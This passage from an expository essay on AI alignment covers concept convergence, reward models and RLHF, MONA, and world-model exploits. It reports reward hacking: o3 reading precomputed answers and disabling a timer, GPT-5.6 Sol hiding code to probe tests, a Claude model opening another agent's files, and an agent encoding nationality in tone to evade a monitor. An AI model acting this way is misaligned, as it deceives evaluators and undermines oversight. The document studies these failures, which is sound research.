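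A more systematic line of research compares models with each other. For each input, a neural network computes a list of numbers called a representation. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) reports that as vision models and language models get larger, the distances between items' representations become more similar from model to model. The paper proposes that AI models are converging on a shared statistical model of reality, which it compares to Plato's ideal reality.

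Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, repeated the test on 204 pairings of a vision model with a language model, using 1,024 images and their captions. One of their measures counts shared neighbours. For a picture of a teapot, it takes the ten pictures with the closest representations in the vision model and the ten captions closest to the teapot's caption in the language model, then counts the items that appear in both groups. Unrelated models would share about 1 percent of neighbours by chance (10 out of 1,023). Other measures, such as centred kernel alignment (CKA), compare the relations among all the items at once.

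Model size can raise similarity scores even when two models have nothing in common. A large model may produce several thousand numbers for each item. With only 1,024 items, even random lists that long will look somewhat similar on a measure like CKA. Researchers also usually report the best match between any layer of one model and any layer of the other. Two models with 30 layers each allow 900 comparisons, so the best score may be high by chance.

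To correct for both effects, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the captions so that each went with a random image, found the best match again, and repeated this many times. Let $\tau$ be a score that shuffled data would exceed only about 5 percent of the time. On a measure with a maximum of 1, the corrected score is

$$s_{\text{cal}} = \max\left(\frac{s_{\text{obs}} - \tau}{1 - \tau},\ 0\right)$$

For example, an observed score of 0.40 with $\tau = 0.30$ becomes 0.14. For each measure, they then calculated how strongly the scores correlated with the language models' ability:

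| Measure | Correlation before correction | After correction |
|---|---|---|
| CKA, over all items | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| Procrustes distance, over all items | 0.89 | 0.39 |
| Shared neighbours | about 0.85 | about 0.85 |

More capable models matched each other more closely on which items are neighbours, but not on how far apart the items are. Gröger and colleagues therefore proposed a weaker "Aristotelian" hypothesis, that models converge on local neighbourhoods. They found a similar pattern between language and video models, though the smaller video models showed no clear trend.

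Researchers still disagree about what these results mean. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, show that correcting a maximum over layters can itself remove the trend, so models may be converging globally after all. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) points out that the local and global measures differ in what they compare as well as in scale, so the contrast between their results is hard to interpret.

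Agreement about neighbours may be enough for many goals. If two models both put cups of tea close together, people could label a few examples in each and find most of the rest. Distances matter more for deciding borderline cases, such as whether very weak tea still counts as tea.

These experiments are weaker evidence about systems that learn in very different ways. The language models learned from text that people wrote, so they could copy human categories. A system trained only on sensor readings might not converge on the same neighbourhoods. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) likewise suggests that the models alone are unlikely to explain the agreement, because a representation also depends on the data. It notes that there is no consensus on what the models are converging to.

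Models can also represent a problem similarly and then reason about it differently. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) compared 16 language models from eight families on 800 reasoning problems. Their representations had an average CKA score of 0.875 before the models settled on an answer and 0.274 afterward. Gröger and colleagues' findings are a reason for caution about any uncorrected CKA score, but model size probably doesn't explain such a large drop within the same group of models.

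A more philosophical criticism is that similar structure doesn't establish what a representation is about. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) connects this to the disjunction problem. If a state inside a network occurs in response to both tea and brown water, it could represent tea, or it could represent "tea or brown water". Two networks that make the same mistake will agree with each other, so their agreement doesn't settle which of these the state represents. The paper suggests looking at how a system uses the representation in a task. For the kitchen machine, one could check whether the state changes when somebody swaps the tea for brown water in sight of the machine.

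### When a concept's features come apart

A concept that works well in every familiar case can still fail in a new one. Stuart Armstrong calls this "model splintering" in *"Generalised" models*, a set of slides about extending moral categories. His example uses two imaginary kinds of object. "Bleggs" are blue, furry, egg-shaped objects that glow and contain vanadium, while "rubes" are smooth red cubes that contain palladium and don't glow. A furry red egg that contains vanadium and doesn't glow fits neither description.

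Among the familiar objects, colour and shape each settle whether something is a blegg, so the category satisfies the redundancy condition for a natural latent. Redundancy fails for the red egg, because its colour points to a rube and its shape to a blegg. Alice and Bob may have had the same concept while they had seen only familiar objects, because the theorem assumes that they agree about the probabilities of what they observe. The theorem doesn't determine what either of them should call the red egg.

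Armstrong also gives a human example, a Croatian in the 1980s who is both a communist and a Yugoslav nationalist. A person could hold all three loyalties together then. After Yugoslavia broke up, anyone trying to serve this person's values would have to decide which loyalty came first, and the person's behaviour in the 1980s might not show which.

This is a serious problem for a goal because a machine that searches for high scores may create the unusual cases itself. Armstrong treats several familiar failures as examples of splintering. For instance, when an agent takes control of its reward channel, a high reward no longer goes with the behaviour people wanted. Likewise, a machine told to make something hot, brown, bitter and caffeinated could probably find an easier way than brewing tea.

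His proposed tool is a "generalised model", which consists of features, a set of possible environments, and probabilities $Q$ for them. A relation $r$ links each environment in an old model to those it could correspond to in a new one. For any set $E$ of old environments, it has to satisfy

$$Q_{\text{old}}(E) \le Q_{\text{new}}(r(E))$$

and a matching condition in the other direction. When engineers divide the tumour cells into drug-sensitive and drug-resistant ones, "10 cells" in the old model corresponds to every combination that adds up to 10 in the new one. Armstrong calls this a refinement, and says that most changes of model are refinements followed by better probabilities. He admits that his formalism doesn't yet include those improvements to the probabilities. The relation can also connect an old concept to several new ones without showing which of them the owner wanted.

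### Very different physics

The most direct argument against shared concepts is that a more intelligent system may have no use for ours. *Will AGI Learn Alien Concepts?* gives three reasons to expect this. First, there may be many good ways to divide up the world, and people's choice among them depends partly on human needs and brains. Second, better concepts than ours may exist for a given task. Third, the world may be very different from how people describe it, so that a more accurate model has less in common with ours.

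The essay applies these reasons more strongly to some concepts than to others. It considers everyday concepts, such as trees, chairs and people, fairly unlikely to be replaced once a system can pick them out reliably, since there may be no better way to recognize a dog than by the features people use. Physicists have replaced the ancient Greeks' ideas about matter, but the concept of a dog has changed much less. A system is much more likely to form new theoretical concepts than new everyday ones. The same is true of specialized concepts, because they depend on particular interests, and nobody would invent the concept of a pawn without wanting to play chess. Tea seems to be partly everyday and partly specialized. Anyone who models kitchens will notice a hot brown liquid, but someone with no interest in drinks may see little reason to distinguish tea from other infusions.

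A machine could predict everything in the kitchen by simulating quantum fields. It could predict that the owner will say "thank you for the tea" without having a variable for tea, since the simulation includes the sound waves. If its latent variables meet the theorem's assumptions, they still determine the temperature and composition of the liquid. But the translation from those variables to temperature and composition could be enormous, and teaching it by example would run into the same ambiguity as the labelled photographs of diamonds.

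No real computer could run such a simulation, or simulate the tumour atom by atom, so a real machine would have to summarize, though it might use concepts that people have never thought of.

In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky*, Wentworth writes that his main difference from Yudkowsky is that Yudkowsky basically rejects the natural abstraction hypothesis. *Natural Abstractions*, by Erik Jenner, Leon Lang and Lawrence Chan, summarizes the hypothesis as the claim that many cognitive systems learn to use similar abstractions. Yudkowsky has written that an advanced AI's thoughts would not be "built up from the same concepts you use". Wentworth's own view is close to the hypothesis, and he writes that his beliefs would look much like Yudkowsky's if he rejected it too. If the hypothesis is false, an AI could have no reliable version of a goal such as "keep humans around", because its concept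 of a human would differ from ours and it might replace people with something that fits its concept and takes fewer resources. Wentworth gives Yudkowsky about a 10 to 20 percent chance of being right about this, and says a 99 percent probability of doom would be reasonable in that case.

Yudkowsky's reply is less absolute. He wouldn't be surprised to find distinct thoughts about electrons in an AI. He expects an AI's concepts to differ more from ours when they concern action, and most when they are "reflective", meaning that their boundaries depend on the mind that uses them. His example is that an AI that doesn't experience effort as people do might have several other categories in place of "easy to understand". He considers human values heavily reflective, because much of what people want concerns their own experiences and control over their own future. On this view, a machine could share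 the concept of tea but not the concept of a drink that its owner finds comforting.

One commenter thinks that an AI would still need such concepts to predict people. It is easier to predict students' mistakes on a maths problem if you know the right answer, and it may be easier to predict what people will do if you know what they are trying to achieve. This seems right for an AI that often predicts people, though the commenter adds that an AI can represent human values without sharing them. Another commenter argues that an AI with completely alien concepts couldn't learn about electrons from our books, because it wouldn't understand them, and would have to redo centuries of experiments. That is a good reply to the extreme version of the view, but it is weaker against Yudkowsky's version, in which an AI can understand electrons.

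Yudkowsky also doubts that present training methods can reliably direct an AI at any chosen concept, even if it has that concept in a usable form. He guesses that this is most of what he and Wentworth disagree about. Wentworth doesn't think so, because he doesn't expect ordinary training to do this either. He has some hope for "retargeting the search", a method in which people would find the part of a trained system that searches for plans and give it a different target. In the tea machine, they would have to find both the planner and the variable for tea, then connect them.

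## The case for scoring answers instead of defining outcomes

Someone who asks how to make tea wants a recipe, and most people can tell a good recipe from a bad one without knowing what tea is made of. The fourth position uses this ability. People give a system a way to score answers, and the system searches for the one with the highest score. Nobody has to find a variable for tea inside the system or connect it to a planner.

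In *Google may be trying to take over the world*, private_messaging describes a system that receives a question $Q$ and outputs

$$A^* = \arg\max_A f(Q, A)$$

Unlike the search for a tumour treatment, this search needs no model to predict what each plan would do. The comment also suggests that a program could learn many of the properties of $f$ from recorded conversations between people.

The other main participant saw that this could fail through "wireheading", in which an agent gets its reward without doing what the reward was for. If the system learns from its scores, wireheading becomes a form of overfitting, where a learned function matches its examples but goes wrong elsewhere. If all the good recipes in the recorded conversations happened to be polite, $f$ might give polite recipes high scores, and the search could return one that is extremely polite but makes bad tea.

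### Learning the score from comparisons

AI developers later built functions of this kind, which they call reward models, mostly from people's choices between pairs of answers. In 2017, Paul Christiano and colleagues showed people pairs of short clips of a simulated robot and asked which looked more like a backflip. They trained a neural network to predict the choices, and trained the robot to get high scores from the network. The robot learned to do backflips with about 900 comparisons, and nobody had to define a backflip in terms of joint angles. Nisan Stiennon and colleagues applied the method to summaries of Reddit posts in 2020, and Long Ouyang and colleagues used it in 2022 to train language models to follow instructions.

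Each item of data consists of a question, two answers and a label that records which answer a person preferred. Let $A^+$ be the preferred answer and $A^-$ the other one. Training adjusts $f$ to reduce the loss

$$L = -\ln \sigma\big(f(Q, A^+) - f(Q, A^-)\big), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-x}}$$

The function $\sigma$ turns the difference between two scores into a probability that a person will prefer $A^+$. The loss is small when $f$ gives a high probability to the choice the person made.

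Suppose one answer says to steep the leaves for four minutes and the other says to boil them for twenty. An untrained $f$ gives 0.2 to steeping and 0.6 to boiling, but the rater prefers steeping. The difference is −0.4, so the predicted probability of the rater's choice is 0.40 and the loss is 0.91. If a training step raises the steeping score by 0.6 and lowers the boiling score by 0.6, the probability becomes 0.69 and the loss falls to 0.37. (In practice the step changes the network's weights, so the scores of similar answers change too. This is how $f$ comes to rate recipes that nobody has compared.)

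Raters often disagree. If three out of four prefer steeping, the average loss is lowest when the difference between the scores is $\ln 3 \approx 1.10$, because $\sigma(1.10) = 0.75$. So $f$ learns how often raters choose an answer, not how much better the tea is. The scores would be the same whether those three slightly preferred steeped tea or found boiled tea disgusting.

The developers then use $f$ to train the language model that writes the answers, which they call the policy. It gives each answer a probability $\pi(A \mid Q)$. A common objective is to raise the average score while staying close to the original policy $\pi_0$:

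$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}_{A \sim \pi}\big[f(Q, A)\big] - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0)$$

The second term is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, and $\beta$ sets how much it counts. The best policy gives each answer a probability proportional to $\pi_0(A \mid Q)\, e^{f(Q,A)/\beta}$. If the original model recommends steeping 20 percent of the time and boiling 80 percent, a score difference of $\ln 3$ has these effects:

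| $\beta$ | Odds of steeping multiplied by | New share of steeping answers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 43% |
| 0.5 | 9 | 69% |
| 0.1 | 59,049 | 99.99% |

Real training approximates this by sampling answers, scoring them and making the better ones more likely.

The same arithmetic applies when the raters are wrong. They read the recipes but didn't taste the tea, so if three out of four had preferred boiling because it sounded thorough, a small $\beta$ would have made nearly every answer recommend boiling. Stiennon and colleagues found a milder version of this problem. When they trained hard enough against their reward model, the scores it gave kept rising while people liked the summaries less.

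Comparisons by people are now only one source of scores. AI models also rate answers, sometimes against written principles. IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model 'cheats'* attributes many recent gains in reasoning to reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks the work, for example by running a model's code against a set of tests. This method still scores an answer, but the score depends on what happens when the code runs.

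### Forecasts and results

An owner can rate a recipe by reading it and predicting how the tea will turn out, or by making the tea and tasting it. Tasting catches mistakes that a reader would miss. But it also makes the score depend on events after the answer, and a system that learns from such scores can learn to influence those events in unintended ways, such as by adding a lot of brandy to the recipe, which would probably raise the taster's score.

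Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, studied this difference in tasks with several steps. Ordinary reinforcement learning gives an action credit for all the rewards that follow it. In MONA, short for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval, an action gets credit only for its immediate reward $r^I$ and an approval reward $r^A$, which is an overseer's estimate of how useful the action will be later:

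$$\text{ordinary: } \sum_{j=i}^{T} \gamma^{j-i} r_j \qquad\qquad \text{MONA: } r^I_i + r^A_i$$

The overseer can think as far ahead as they like, but they give approval without seeing the action's results. The agent can therefore learn long plans only to the extent that the overseer understands why each step is useful.

In one experiment, a language model wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. Another model scored the tests for correctness but not for how much of the problem they covered. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that easy tests and thorough tests both score 1, and that the code then passes all the easy tests but only 60 percent of the thorough ones. Ordinary training gives writing easy tests a total of $1 + 1 = 2$ and writing thorough ones $1 + 0.6 = 1.6$, so it favours easy tests. MONA gives the test-writing step 1 in either case, so it doesn't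 favour easy tests.

The results fit this explanation. The ordinarily trained agent learned to write correct but trivial tests, such as a set in which every test had the same right answer. It scored higher than the MONA agent during training, but its code did worse on thorough held-out tests. The researchers had told the model to act as a bad programmer to leave room for improvement, and they think this affected its learning in subtle ways.

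Another experiment used invented loan applications in which the applicant's nationality always predicted the "correct" decision, while their cash flow predicted it only 70 percent of the time. The agent had to rewrite each application without the nationality and then decide using only the rewritten text, while a second model penalized any mention of nationality. After ordinary training, the agent almost never triggered the penalty, yet it scored higher than anyone could without knowing the nationality. It had learned to signal nationality through the tone of its summary, describing an English applicant's income in more worrying terms than a Welsh applicant's even when their finances were identical. Changing the nationality on an application greatly reduced this agent's accuracy but had no effect on that of the MONA agent, which scored about as well as possible without knowing the nationality.

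Farquhar and colleagues then made the approval depend on results again. They had a frozen model make the loan decision from each summary and scored the summary by the model's success. The agent again learned to hide the nationality in the tone, because this helped the frozen model decide. This is good evidence that MONA's protection depends on where the approval comes from as well as on the short horizon.

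They also built a small grid in which a camera watches a hole and the agent is supposed to push one box into it. An agent that planned far enough ahead used one box to block the camera, then pushed both boxes in for extra reward, much like the tea machine with a photograph taped over its lens. A fully short-sighted agent given accurate approval pushed in one box, as intended. When the researchers added noise to the approval, the agent had to plan further ahead to do the job at all, but even with a lot of noise, there were some planning horizons at which it did the job without blocking the camera.

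MONA has drawbacks. In 2016 the Go program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, helped by a move that strong players at first took for a blunder. A human overseer would probably not have approved it, so a MONA agent would be unlikely to learn it. Asking better forecasters would help, but it could also lead the agent to cheat again. If the overseer based approval on a prediction market, traders might notice the hidden nationality and correctly forecast a high score, which would reward the agent for hiding it. Farquhar and colleagues don't recommend MONA for current systems, whose failures they consider mostly detectable and limited in harm.

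MONA also doesn't prevent an answer from earning an undeserved score in a single step. A model could still flatter its user, or write code that recognizes the expected tests and prints the right outputs. The paper includes a proof that a MONA agent has no incentive to control later states or rewards, but the agent can still gain by misleading whoever approves the current step. $f(Q, A)$ has the same weakness in the tea example. MONA therefore helps most when people can divide a task into steps small enough to judge reliably.

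### Barnett's argument about GPT-4

The 2014 proposal lacked a good $f$. Matthew Barnett (2023), in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, argued that GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest language model, was well on the way to providing something like one. He was addressing what MIRI researchers had called value identification, the problem of specifying a function that distinguishes good outcomes from bad. GPT-4 usually gave sensible answers to ethical questions and did what people meant rather than what they typed. Barnett expected that people would soon be able to ask a model whether an outcome was good and use its reply as the outcome's value, about as reliably as if they had asked a person.

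This claim is stronger than saying that GPT-4 understands human values, because a system could understand them perfectly and still lie or say nothing, and then nobody would have a function to use. It is weaker than saying that GPT-4 cares about human values, which Barnett says he isn't arguing.

Barnett thought MIRI should become more optimistic because its researchers had described specification as a hard problem in its own right. In a 2017 talk, Nate Soares used the scene in *Fantasia* where Mickey Mouse orders an enchanted broom to fill a cauldron and the broom floods the room. Soares said the first difficulty was that the broom's objective left out other things Mickey cared about. Barnett didn't expect near-future AI systems to fail dramatically at a task like that.

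The function Barnett describes takes a different input from the one sought in some of the older writing. An Arbital page he quotes describes a function that takes a "complete but purely physical description of the universe". GPT-4 takes text, so somebody has to describe the kitchen to it first. If the description leaves out the washing-up liquid in the cup, GPT-4 can't take it into account. Barnett's function is therefore much closer to $f(Q, A)$ than to a utility function over microstates, and it avoids the rule $c$ in the same way, by leaving people or other software to connect the words to matter.

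Yudkowsky replied that he had never expected a superintelligence to have trouble predicting what people would approve of. He thought the hard part was getting human values into an AI's preferences rather than its predictions, and that the complexity of human values matters because it makes this harder and more dangerous. A MIRI document that Barnett quotes gives a similar example from evolution. People can learn that natural selection "intended" sex for reproduction without deciding to give up contraceptives.

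One commenter summarized Barnett's side as saying that a program could now refer to human values with a very short instruction, roughly "call GPT and ask it what's good". Another answered that "dial a random phone number and ask the person who answers" is also short, but that nobody thinks it solves much of the problem. Others objected that a stranger on the phone is slow and knows nothing about the decision, while developers can build a language model into the system and give it the full context. That is a good reason to prefer the language model as an adviser, but it doesn't explain why the system would follow the advice.

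Some participants doubted that predicting preferences is so distinct from having them. One asked what evidence could show that GPT-4 only predicts human preferences and doesn't have them. Stephen McAleese saw no clear line between the two, because developers initialize a reward model from a pretrained language model, so it should contain all of that model's knowledge. Vojta Kovarik accepted that current language models care about people's preferences, but thought the problem had always been to make powerful systems care robustly. Such systems would have to generalize correctly to new situations, have no competing aims, and keep working under much stronger optimization.

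Barnett's argument strongly supports answer scoring, which requires a function that people can use but doesn't require that function to have goals. Yudkowsky's reply applies to the other part of the design, the system that developers train to get high scores. That system could learn to do what the score was meant to measure, or something else that raises the score.

### Systems that know what the user meant

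Experiments have since tested this with scores that programs calculate. *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), by the nonprofit METR, describes tests of OpenAI's o3 model on software and research tasks. One task was to write a fast program for a graphics processor. o3 wrote code that searched the computer's memory for the right answer, which the scoring program had already calculated, and returned it. The code also disabled a step that the scoring program needed to measure the running time, so o3's program appeared almost infinitely fast.

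METR then asked o3 ten times whether this plan fitted the user's intention, and it answered "no" every time. On a different task, o3 still planned to cheat in most runs when testers told it to solve the problem in the intended way or not to cheat. It planned to cheat in 14 of 20 runs when the prompt presented the work as helping scientists with consequential research.

So ignorance of what the user wanted is a poor explanation for o3's cheating on at least some tasks. By contrast, an older agent that learned to play the boat-racing game CoastRunners had no general knowledge of boats or races, so it couldn't have known that it wasn't playing as intended. However, o3's answers don't show what produced its plan, since it gave them afterwards in response to a direct question. On some other tasks, it reliably answered that its cheating did fit the user's intentions. METR also points out that o3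 receives no reward for its scores on these tests, and interprets the cheating as a habit that o3 learned during earlier training, in environments that were probably similar.

How often o3 cheated depended heavily on the task. METR found cheating in 0.7 percent of its runs on one broad set of tasks, though METR may have missed some. The rate was more than 43 times higher on a set of AI research tasks, possibly because o3 could read the entire scoring function there, which made it easier to get around. The research tasks may also have been harder.

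A year later, cheating made it difficult to measure another OpenAI model at all. METR (2026) tried to estimate the 50 percent time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol, which is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled person, that the model completes half the time. METR counts as cheating any attempt to improve a result by exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids. In one case, GPT-5.6 Sol hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the tests it would have to pass. Its detected cheating rate was higher than that of any public model METR had evaluated with the same basic setup. The estimate published in June 2026 depends almost entirely on what one does with those runs:

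| How METR counts cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95 percent confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures, its usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | Over 270 hours | Outside the range METR considers reliable |

METR doesn't consider any of these numbers a robust measurement. The highest one credits GPT-5.6 Sol with work it didn't do. The lowest one treats a run with cheating as a failure, even if the model could have completed the task honestly. METR also thinks that the wording of the instructions and the prompts in its testing software can affect how often a model cheats. (OpenAI had the right to review the post before publication, but METR says the review didn't change its conclusions.)

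The same runs produced a score of either 11.3 hours or more than 270 hours, so a high score was very weak evidence that the model had done what the testers wanted. This problem is in $f$ and would exist whether or not GPT-5.6 Sol understood the tasks. The results don't establish how well it understood them. Finding a way around a test requires some understanding of the test, but no view about why the testers wrote it.

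CheatBench, from the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, tests for cheating by placing a shortcut, such as a file with the solution, in tasks from ten categories, including mathematics and programming. Infobae's *Las IA más tramposas quedan al descubierto, según estudio* (2026) reports attempted cheating rates from 48.2 percent for OpenAI's Astra to 81.5 percent for xAI's Grok 4.6. The tasks don't explicitly forbid the shortcuts, so some of these attempts may be honest disagreements about what was allowed. It is harder to explain the behavior of one Claude Opus model from Anthropic that way. After seven failed attempts to design a protein, it found another agent's designs, wrote that it would be wrong to look at them, and immediately opened the file.

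Cheating rates vary widely between models. IT Brew reports CheatBench rates of 11 percent for Claude Opus 5.5 and 78 percent for Grok. Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* reports a similarly wide range in tests by the security company Gray Swan, from 0.8 percent for GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8 percent for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. The tests aren't comparable, but the low rates are encouraging because they suggest that training for high scores doesn't have to produce frequent cheating.

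Most of this evidence concerns tests scored by a program or against a known solution, and a recipe for tea can't be scored either way. METR expects something similar when a judge does the scoring, namely answers that convince the judge without doing what the user wanted. The flattering or thorough-sounding recipe would be an example, as would the polite recipe from 2014.

A participant in the 2014 thread expected companies to quickly scrap and rewrite any AI that overfitted its goals, since such an AI would be a failed product. METR agrees that developers have this incentive, but thinks the problem may not be easy to solve, because several companies' models still cheated in 2025. Developers could train a model against a monitor that detects cheating, but this also rewards cheating that the monitor misses. Farquhar and colleagues compare it to treating an infection with a weak antibiotic,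 which leaves the resistant bacteria. METR therefore suggests repairing the scoring function when somebody discovers an exploit, rather than punishing the model for using it. With a learned $f$, that could mean collecting new comparisons in which people mark the bad answers down, which they can do only after someone notices that the answers are bad.

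## Does a plan found inside a model work outside it?

The frozen tumour model scores a plan before any patient follows it, and it may take years to learn whether the score was right. No model of a tumour is perfect, so some plans will do worse in the patient than in the model. A program that searches for the highest score is especially likely to return one of these plans, even if the model's scores are not too high on average.

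### The optimizer's curse

Suppose three treatments would each give a patient 50 more weeks of life. A model estimates the benefit of each one, and each estimate is equally likely to be 10 weeks too high or 10 weeks too low. A doctor who picks a treatment at random will see an estimate of 50 weeks on average, which is correct. A doctor who picks the treatment with the highest estimate will see 60 weeks unless all three estimates are too low, which happens one time in eight. The average is then

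$$\tfrac{7}{8} \times 60 + \tfrac{1}{8} \times 40 = 57.5$$

The patient still gets 50 weeks. With ten treatments, all the estimates are too low only one time in 1,024, so the doctor almost always expects 60.

Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, showed that this happens very generally. If people choose the option with the highest estimate, they should expect it to turn out worse than estimated, even if every estimate is unbiased. Their simplest example has three options with a true value of zero and independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the three estimates averages 0.85. With more options, it keeps rising:

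| Options compared | Average of the highest estimate (true value 0) |
|---|---|
| 3 | 0.85 |
| 10 | 1.54 |
| 100 | 2.51 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 |
| 1,000,000 | 4.86 |

The tumour program compares about $10^{95}$ plans, but its model's errors on them are not all independent, because a model that is wrong about one dose schedule will usually be wrong about similar ones in the same way.

The disappointment also shrinks as the real differences between options grow. Smith and Winkler confirmed this in *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (2007), after fixing an error in their simulation. The option with the highest estimate may still be the best choice. If the true values of the plans vary as much as the errors do (and both are normally distributed), a plan that scores 4 points above average has a true value that is, on average, only 2 points above it. Smith and Winkler recommend correcting estimates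 in this way before relying on them.

The search does more damage when the model is less accurate about some plans than about others. Suppose ten familiar plans each have a true value of 0, and the model's estimates of them have a standard deviation of 1. Ten unusual plans each have a true value of −2, and the estimates have a standard deviation of 5. On average, the highest estimate is 1.5 among the familiar plans and 5.7 among the unusual ones. The search will usually return an unusual plan, even though all the unusual plans are worse. This is a simple case of model exploitation, in which a plan scores well because it uses an error in the model, and it can happen even if the program has no information about the error.

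### The tumour comes back

The original tumour model assumed a billion identical cells, and the search returned 90 days of the drug at full dose. Now suppose that 1,000 of the patient's cells are resistant and double every 30 days whatever the dose. The model has no variable for them, so the search returns the same plan:

| Day | Cells in the model | Cells in the patient | Resistant cells among them |
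|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000,000,000 | 1,000,000,000 | 1,000 |
| 30 | 977,000 | 979,000 | 2,000 |
| 60 | 954 | 4,950 | 4,000 |
| 90 | 0.93 | 8,000 | 8,000 |
| 300 | Below 1 | 1,020,000 | 1,020,000 |
| 600 | Below 1 | 1,050,000,000 | 1,050,000,000 |

The model reports a cure on day 90, but near day 600 the tumour is back to its original size.

The model's errors in this case are systematic. No schedule of this drug can remove the resistant cells, so the model was wrong about every plan it predicted would succeed and right about the rest. If the model had included those cells, the program would have found no successful plan.

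The omission would have been hard to discover from ordinary data. Suppose a scanner can only detect tumours of a million cells or more. The tumour shrinks below that size around day 30, when resistant cells make up only 0.2 percent of it. Every scan until then fits the model almost perfectly, and later scans detect no tumour until around day 300. An engineer who checked the model against the first month of scans would have had good reason to trust it.

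The visualizer in the 2014 procedure wouldn't help either, because it draws its pictures from the same model and would show a patient with no tumour. People can use it to reject a plan that looks absurd, but this plan looks like ordinary chemotherapy.

private_messaging had foreseen the absurd kind of failure in the warning about a hacked protein-folding simulator. The same comment in *Google may be trying to take over the world* adds that unintended solutions become a nuisance well before an AI reaches human intelligence, so on this view people need to deal with them just to get a useful product. That is a fair reason to expect engineers to work on the problem, but some errors in a model cause no visible nuisance until long after somebody has carried out the plan.

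### Exploits in simulators and learned games

*AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) collects 26 accounts of AI systems that surprised the people who built them, including several that involve simulators. In one experiment, Bowen Baker and colleagues trained two teams of agents to play hide-and-seek in a simulated playground with movable blocks, ramps and walls. The playground originally had no boundary, so the hiders picked up a wall and ran backwards indefinitely, holding it between themselves and the seekers. After the researchers enclosed the playground, the seekers learned to climb on top of a box and "surf" it to the hiders' shelter, which worked because the simulator let agents push themselves along even when they weren't touching the ground. The hiders learned to push ramps into a corner at an angle that sent the ramps through the wall and out of the game.

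People wrote that simulator by hand, but engineers can also train a neural network to predict what a game will do and use it as the simulator. Ha and Schmidhuber (2018) did this in *World Models* with a scene from the video game Doom in which the player has to dodge fireballs that monsters throw across a room. The score is the number of time steps the player survives, up to 2,100 (about a minute). An average of 750 counts as solving the task.

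They first recorded 10,000 games in which the player moved at random. One network learned to compress each frame into 64 numbers, and another learned to predict the next 64 numbers and whether the player would die. Then they trained a small controller to survive inside these predictions, without access to the real game.

In early experiments, the controller learned movements that stopped the monsters from shooting. If a fireball started to form anyway, the controller made it vanish by moving in a certain way. Neither trick works in Doom itself. The controller had access to the internal state of the network predicting the game, which made it easier to steer the network into wrong predictions. Unlike the resistant cells, this exploit was visible to anyone who watched the simulated game.

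Ha and Schmidhuber could change how much randomness the predictions contained, using a setting called temperature. They trained controllers at five temperatures and tested each in 100 real games:

| Temperature | Average score in the model | Average score in the real game |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 | 193 |
| 0.50 | 2,060 | 196 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 | 868 |
| 1.15 | 918 | 1,092 |
| 1.30 | 732 | 753 |

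A player that moves at random survives an average of 210 steps in the real game. The controller trained at the lowest temperature did slightly worse, lasting between five and six seconds, despite a nearly perfect score in the model. At that temperature the predicted monsters never shoot, whatever the player does, so the controller had nothing to dodge. At a temperature of 1.15, the simulated fireballs were less predictable than the real ones, and the controller lasted about 31 seconds in the real game, longer than the best entry on the public leaderboard, which scored 820 steps.

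This is good evidence that plans can transfer from a learned model. But someone who saw only the scores inside the model would have chosen the controller trained at 0.10. Ha and Schmidhuber knew that 1.15 was the best setting because they had tried all five controllers in the real game.

### Dreamer 4

*Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap, 2025) describes an agent, Dreamer 4, that learned a much harder task: looking for diamonds in Minecraft, a game in which players explore a landscape, dig up materials and make tools. An experienced player needs about 20 minutes, or 24,000 mouse and keyboard actions, to get a diamond. Dreamer 4 learned from 2,541 hours of recorded human play and from practice inside a model trained on those recordings, without playing the real game.

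The researchers then tested the agent in 1,000 hour-long games, each in a new random world. It made a stone pickaxe in more than 90 percent of them and an iron pickaxe in 29 percent, and it found a diamond in 0.7 percent. Practice in the model helped most with the hardest steps. An agent built on Google's Gemma 3 model, which learned only by imitating the recordings, made an iron pickaxe in 11 percent of games.

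These successes are more impressive because the model of Minecraft is, in the words of Hafner and colleagues, "far from a full clone of the game". It works from the last 9.6 seconds of play, and items in the player's inventory sometimes change for no reason. Still, a person playing inside the model could complete 14 of 16 test tasks, such as building a wall or riding a boat, compared with 5 in the best earlier model tested.

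Several features of the training discouraged the agent from exploiting the model. Each practice run started from a situation in the recordings. The training also penalized the agent for behaving very differently from a frozen copy that imitated human players, much as developers penalize a language model for moving far from its original policy. The researchers used extra recordings of players who completed a task to teach the agent how to act, but not to train the model's predictions, because a model trained on too many successes will predict success too often.

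Dreamer 4 also has an advantage over the 90-day tumour plan, which is a fixed list of doses, because it learned a policy, a rule for choosing the next action from what is on the screen. If the real game differs from the model, the agent sees the difference and can respond to it. A doctor who adjusts the dose after each blood test has the same advantage, if the test can detect what the model left out.

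An earlier version of Dreamer learned to find diamonds by playing the real game. *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023) reports that every agent trained this way found diamonds within 100 million steps. This result isn't directly comparable to Dreamer 4's, because the earlier agent could make tools with simplified commands. But the earlier agent's model could also keep learning from the agent's own mistakes, which Dreamer 4's model could not do.

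### Virtual cells

A frozen model of a game is very different from a model that could be used to find a cure for cancer. The closest existing model to the second kind may be a virtual-cell model, which predicts how a cell's gene activity will change after someone turns down a gene or adds a drug. Researchers hope to use such models to try thousands of changes on a computer and test only the best ones in a laboratory.

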